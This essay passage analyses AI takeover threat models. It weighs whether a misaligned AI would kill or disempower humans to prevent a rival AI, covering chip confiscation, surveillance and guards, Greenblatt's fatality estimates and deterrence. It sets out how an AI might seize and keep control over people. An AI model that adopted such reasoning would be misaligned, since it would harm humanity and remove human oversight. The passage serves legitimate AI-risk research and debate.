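The AI would have options besides the two Soares compares, which are killing people and monitoring all of them. Bales points out that it might only need to restrict a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Chips would be an obvious choice, because most are in large data centres and survivors could not replace them. Unlike the inspectors who destroyed Iraq's centrifuge parts, an AI could use what it confiscated, because it could run on the chips. It would probably want to take them anyway, and doing so would remove most of the threat with little extra effort.

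Iraq after 1991 is evidence that governments can suppress a weapons programme without killing the people who know how to restart it. Foreign governments left most of Iraq's nuclear scientists alive and free to work, and 12 years later the country still had no means of enriching uranium. Those governments had moral and political reasons not to kill the scientists, which an AI might not have.

Some chips would escape, and survivors might try to build a new chip industry over several decades. The AI would have to keep looking for factories and unusual uses of electricity, but this would be much easier than watching everyone all the time. Soares could reply that clever people might find some other way to threaten the AI. That is possible, but the argument would no longer depend on people rebuilding AI.

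Bales adds that an AI with unlimited ambitions might treat even minor interference as a threat and impose very harsh controls, though he leaves open whether AIs will have such ambitions. Even an AI with moderate ambitions would leave people permanently unable to challenge it if it took their chips, so they might survive without ever regaining control of their future.

### An AI with near-total control

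Christiano's objection is strongest if the AI is very powerful. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it to well below one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security. For comparison, he says a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

Another commenter in the same discussion suggests that the AI could assign each person several superintelligent guards, which could also run people's homes and infrastructure. The commenter thinks the guards would use little energy compared with human bodies, but that would not be true with 2026 hardware. A human body uses about 100 watts, while a leading model running on four chips would use about 4,000. One such guard for each of 8 billion people would need 32 terawatts, more than the roughly 20 terawatts that the whole world uses.

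However, 32 terawatts is less than a tenth of a trillionth of the sun's output. An AI that could collect much of the sun's energy could easily power several guards per person. It would probably need far less power, because one group of chips can serve many people at once and most people would not need constant attention. An AI limited to the Earth's existing power supply would have more reason to save energy, and could take the chips instead.

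Inspection between sovereign states is a poor model for an AI ruling over people, so Iraq's success in hiding a large nuclear programme from inspectors gives only weak support to Soares's doubts about monitoring. International inspectors need a government's permission to enter and enough proof to persuade other governments to act. An AI with near-total control would need neither. It could search any building, cut off the building's electricity on a vague suspicion and stop the people inside from meeting again. A prison would be a better comparison, though prisons rely on human guards, whom prisoners can sometimes bribe.

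The nuclear record therefore probably makes hiding look easier than it would be for survivors. In one respect it makes hiding look harder, because model weights are much easier to copy than centrifuges. But the copies are useless without chips, so the AI would not have to find every copy.

States also get something in return for accepting inspections. Iran got sanctions relief, and it could expand its programme again after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. People under an AI's control would have no comparable way to respond if it broke a promise to them.

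Soares mainly answers Christiano by saying that his own essay is only about an AI that is utterly indifferent to people, rather than by arguing that guards would take many resources. Such an AI would have no reason to use even a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive if killing them took less. He seems right, but this means that the case against a very powerful AI depends mostly on the fourth premise. If the AI cares about people even slightly, the resources it would save by killing them might be too small to matter.

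Christiano thinks many AIs might care that much, because people would willingly spend more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of goals, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Soares thinks making an AI care even a little about people is almost as hard as giving it exactly the aims its makers want. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, develop this view on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* compares people with horses after the invention of the car. Some horses remained useful, and others survived because their owners loved them in particular.

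Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to remain useful. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that a superintelligence that wanted varied opinions could design a more varied set of AIs. *Resources for Chapter 5* adds that an AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount".

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, suggesting that training on human writing might give AIs roughly the attitude that people would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people probably would not let the octopuses die out if saving them took very few resources and was completely safe. But people's ability to rebuild AI makes sparing them less safe. An AI that would keep harmless people alive might not spare those who could build a rival, unless it could first take away their means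 of doing so.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He guesses that, on average across the possible outcomes, about 50 per cent of people would die, and that there is a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
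|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry expands and makes the Earth unlivable | 15% | About 30% |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | No separate figure |
| Killing people helps the AI take or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25%, on the same condition |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% |

The motive to prevent a rival belongs in the third row. Since Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that industry doesn't cause extinction, that row contributes about 4 of the 25 percentage points for extinction. It contributes up to 21 of the 50 points for expected deaths, or somewhat less because the causes overlap. The row also covers people who die while the AI is taking power and in earlier failed attempts. Greenblatt therefore thinks fear of a rival is unlikely to cause extinction, but it could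 account for a good share of the deaths.

All these figures are judgements, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, partly because others, such as aliens, might compensate it for doing so. A reader who accepted much of his reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If that lower estimate is right, industrial expansion would be far more likely to kill everyone.

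Greenblatt's distinction between deaths from the AI's industrial expansion and deaths from conflict is more useful than his numbers. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so an AI with even very slight concern for them could accept the delay. That concern would probably not save them if killing them helped the AI win a conflict, because the AI would then give up much more than a month by sparing them.

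Another reader thought killing to secure a takeover was by far the most plausible route to extinction, since an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about people building a competitor. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that the AI might do better to build power gradually. He also asked whether killing 90 per cent of people would improve its chances much more than killing 30 per cent. The higher figure might not do much more to prevent a rival, because the remaining people could still rebuild if they had enough chips and skill. If nobody had enough chips, the AI would have little need to kill anyone for this reason.

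### Human latency as a deterrent or a provocation

Fuhrmann described three ways in which states can deter an attack with weapons they have not built. Each is harder to use against an AI, so people's ability to rebuild may not deter it from attacking them.

In deterrence by proliferation, people would threaten to build a rival to the AI if it attacked them, and promise not to build one otherwise. The threat would be believable, even if the rival might be just as dangerous to them, because they would have little left to lose. The promise would be less believable. Japan's government can make commitments about Japan's nuclear plants, but nobody could make them for every group with a hidden model, so the AI would have little reason to refrain from attacking.

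Deterrence by delayed attack requires a war that lasts longer than the breakout time. An AI that expected to win within months would not be deterred by a rival that needed four years to rebuild. Survivors with a stored model might need much less time, so the threat could work if each side held some data centres and the conflict might therefore last longer.

People could never prove to the AI that they had no hidden models left, and this doubt might deter it from attacking. But doubt protects people only if the AI thinks a hidden rival could act without them. If the rival needed people to start it or keep its power on, killing them would remove the danger, so the AI's doubt would give it a reason to attack.

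All three would work best if the AI could not destroy people's ability to rebuild and trusted them not to use it first. If the AI had near-total control, it could take the chips. If it had only partial control, people might deter it better with finished weapons. Bales suggests that if people had sufficiently destructive weapons that could survive a first strike, even a purely selfish AI might leave them the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. This would be ordinary deterrence, which would not depend on the ability to rebuild.

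People could give up their chips to show the AI that they were harmless, instead of threatening it. That might save them if the AI's only reason to kill them was to stop them from building a rival. If it also wanted their land and energy, as Soares expects, they would have given up what little leverage they had, and nobody could make the AI keep a promise to spare them.
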